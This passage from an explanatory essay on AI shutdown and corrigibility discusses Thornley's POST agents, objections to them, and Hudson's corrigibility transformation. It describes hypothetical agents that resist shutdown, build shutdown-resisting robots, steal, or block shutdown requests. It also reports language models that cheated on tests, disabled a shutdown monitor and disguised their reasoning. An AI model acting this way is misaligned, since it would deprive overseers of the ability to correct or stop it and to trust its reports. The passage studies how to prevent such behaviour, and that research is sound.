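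Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that this reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference between a long trajectory and a short one. This shows that the agent is consistent, but its users may still want the extra coins. Some such loss is unavoidable, because an agent that would lengthen its life for a large enough gain has an exchange rate between long and short lives.

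The same feature can make the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if people let it continue. Honest work gives it a 99% chance of continuing and stealing gives it 1%, so the user can expect $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. The agent steals, because that brings in an extra dollar whether or not it continues. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to put a lower value on stealing. But they can do this only after the theft, so it is a weaker safeguard when a single mistake could do great harm.

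A neutral agent may also arrange in advance for shutdown to depend on the news, as the agent with the lottery ticket did. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether its last step is worth 3 or nothing. It could build a robot that resists shutdown only if the step is worth 3. In Thornley's version, the robot raises the agent's expected utility given a late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves it at 2 given an early one, so the agent builds it. Thornley expects the resources needed to build such devices to deter the agent in most cases. If building the robot lowers the agent's utility given an early shutdown, neutrality no longer requires the agent to build it, and its choice depends on the exchange rate.

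John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a different worry in *Why Not Subagents?*, that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to alter themselves to fill the gaps in those preferences. Someone with the ice-cream preferences above might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. An agent could protect itself by adopting an exchange rate, but it might then have a reason to resist shutdown.

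Thornley answers that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint once it has given up mint with chips. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends the same conclusion with formal theorems. These replies show that an agent could keep the gaps in its preferences without ending up worse off. Experiments would have to test whether a trained agent would do so.

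### From shutdown to a new goal

Thornley notes that conditions like POST could apply wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. He doesn't develop this idea for a replaced goal, but one could try grouping histories by whether the goal changes instead of by length.

Suppose the agent expects 40 on v if it keeps its goal and 5 on w if its goal changes. It could give up 1 unit of v to make the change less likely, which would leave it with 39 on v or 5 on w. A neutral agent would refuse, because this is worse if the goal stays the same and no better if it changes. Writing the new goal as 100w + 50 would turn the 5 into 550 whether or not the agent interfered, so it would still refuse.

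The unit would matter when the agent had to prepare for both possibilities. Suppose an action would gain 3 on v if the goal stayed the same and lose 1 on w if it changed. Neutrality wouldn't apply. An agent that added the two groups' utilities would take the action, but would refuse it if the designers had written the new goal as 100w. A compensated agent doesn't have to choose a unit because it gives no weight to w.

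The designers would also have to decide how the agent ranks histories in which its goal changes. If it ranks them by v, it has a motive to stop its later self from pursuing w. If it counts v before the change and w afterwards, it needs an exchange rate between v and w even to evaluate a single history. Shutdown avoids this problem because the agent has no second goal to pursue afterwards.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

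Hudson calls the method used with the fruit-picking agent a corrigibility transformation. It scores each action on the old goal as if the agent had refused updates, and adds a bonus for accepting them. The agent can freely refuse any update, including shutdown, so it has no reason to put effort or resources into preventing one. It also maximizes only its immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.

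Hudson illustrates this with an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, the detour is worth 9 either way, and the bonus is 2:

| What the agent does | Value on the old goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
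| Goes directly and refuses | 10 | 10 |
| Goes directly and accepts | 5 | 12 |
| Presses the button and refuses | 9 | 9 |
| Presses the button and accepts | 9 | 11 |

Under the old goal, the agent would go directly and refuse. If the designers simply banned refusals, it would press the button, because 9 is more than 5. After the transformation, it goes directly and accepts.

This calculation doesn't use the new goal's utility, so that utility's unit and zero point can't affect the result. The old goal's scale doesn't matter either if the agent calculates exactly. Hudson proves that the transformed goal leads to the same ordinary actions as the original until somebody requests an update, provided that preserving the original goal isn't itself part of that goal. But because the reward is calculated as if the agent refuses the update, the agent has no more reason than a compensated one to prepare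 for its new goal.

The old goal's scale does matter when Hudson extends the method to stop the agent from building other agents that resist updates. This version subtracts a penalty for building them, which must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values the old goal can give. If those values run from −20 to 80, the penalty must exceed 100. If the designers multiply the old goal by 100, the penalty must exceed 10,000, but changing the new goal's unit still has no effect.

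Hudson also tried the method on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When their goal was just to pass the tests, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as the original goal encouraged them to, but almost never tried to avoid the resulting shutdown.
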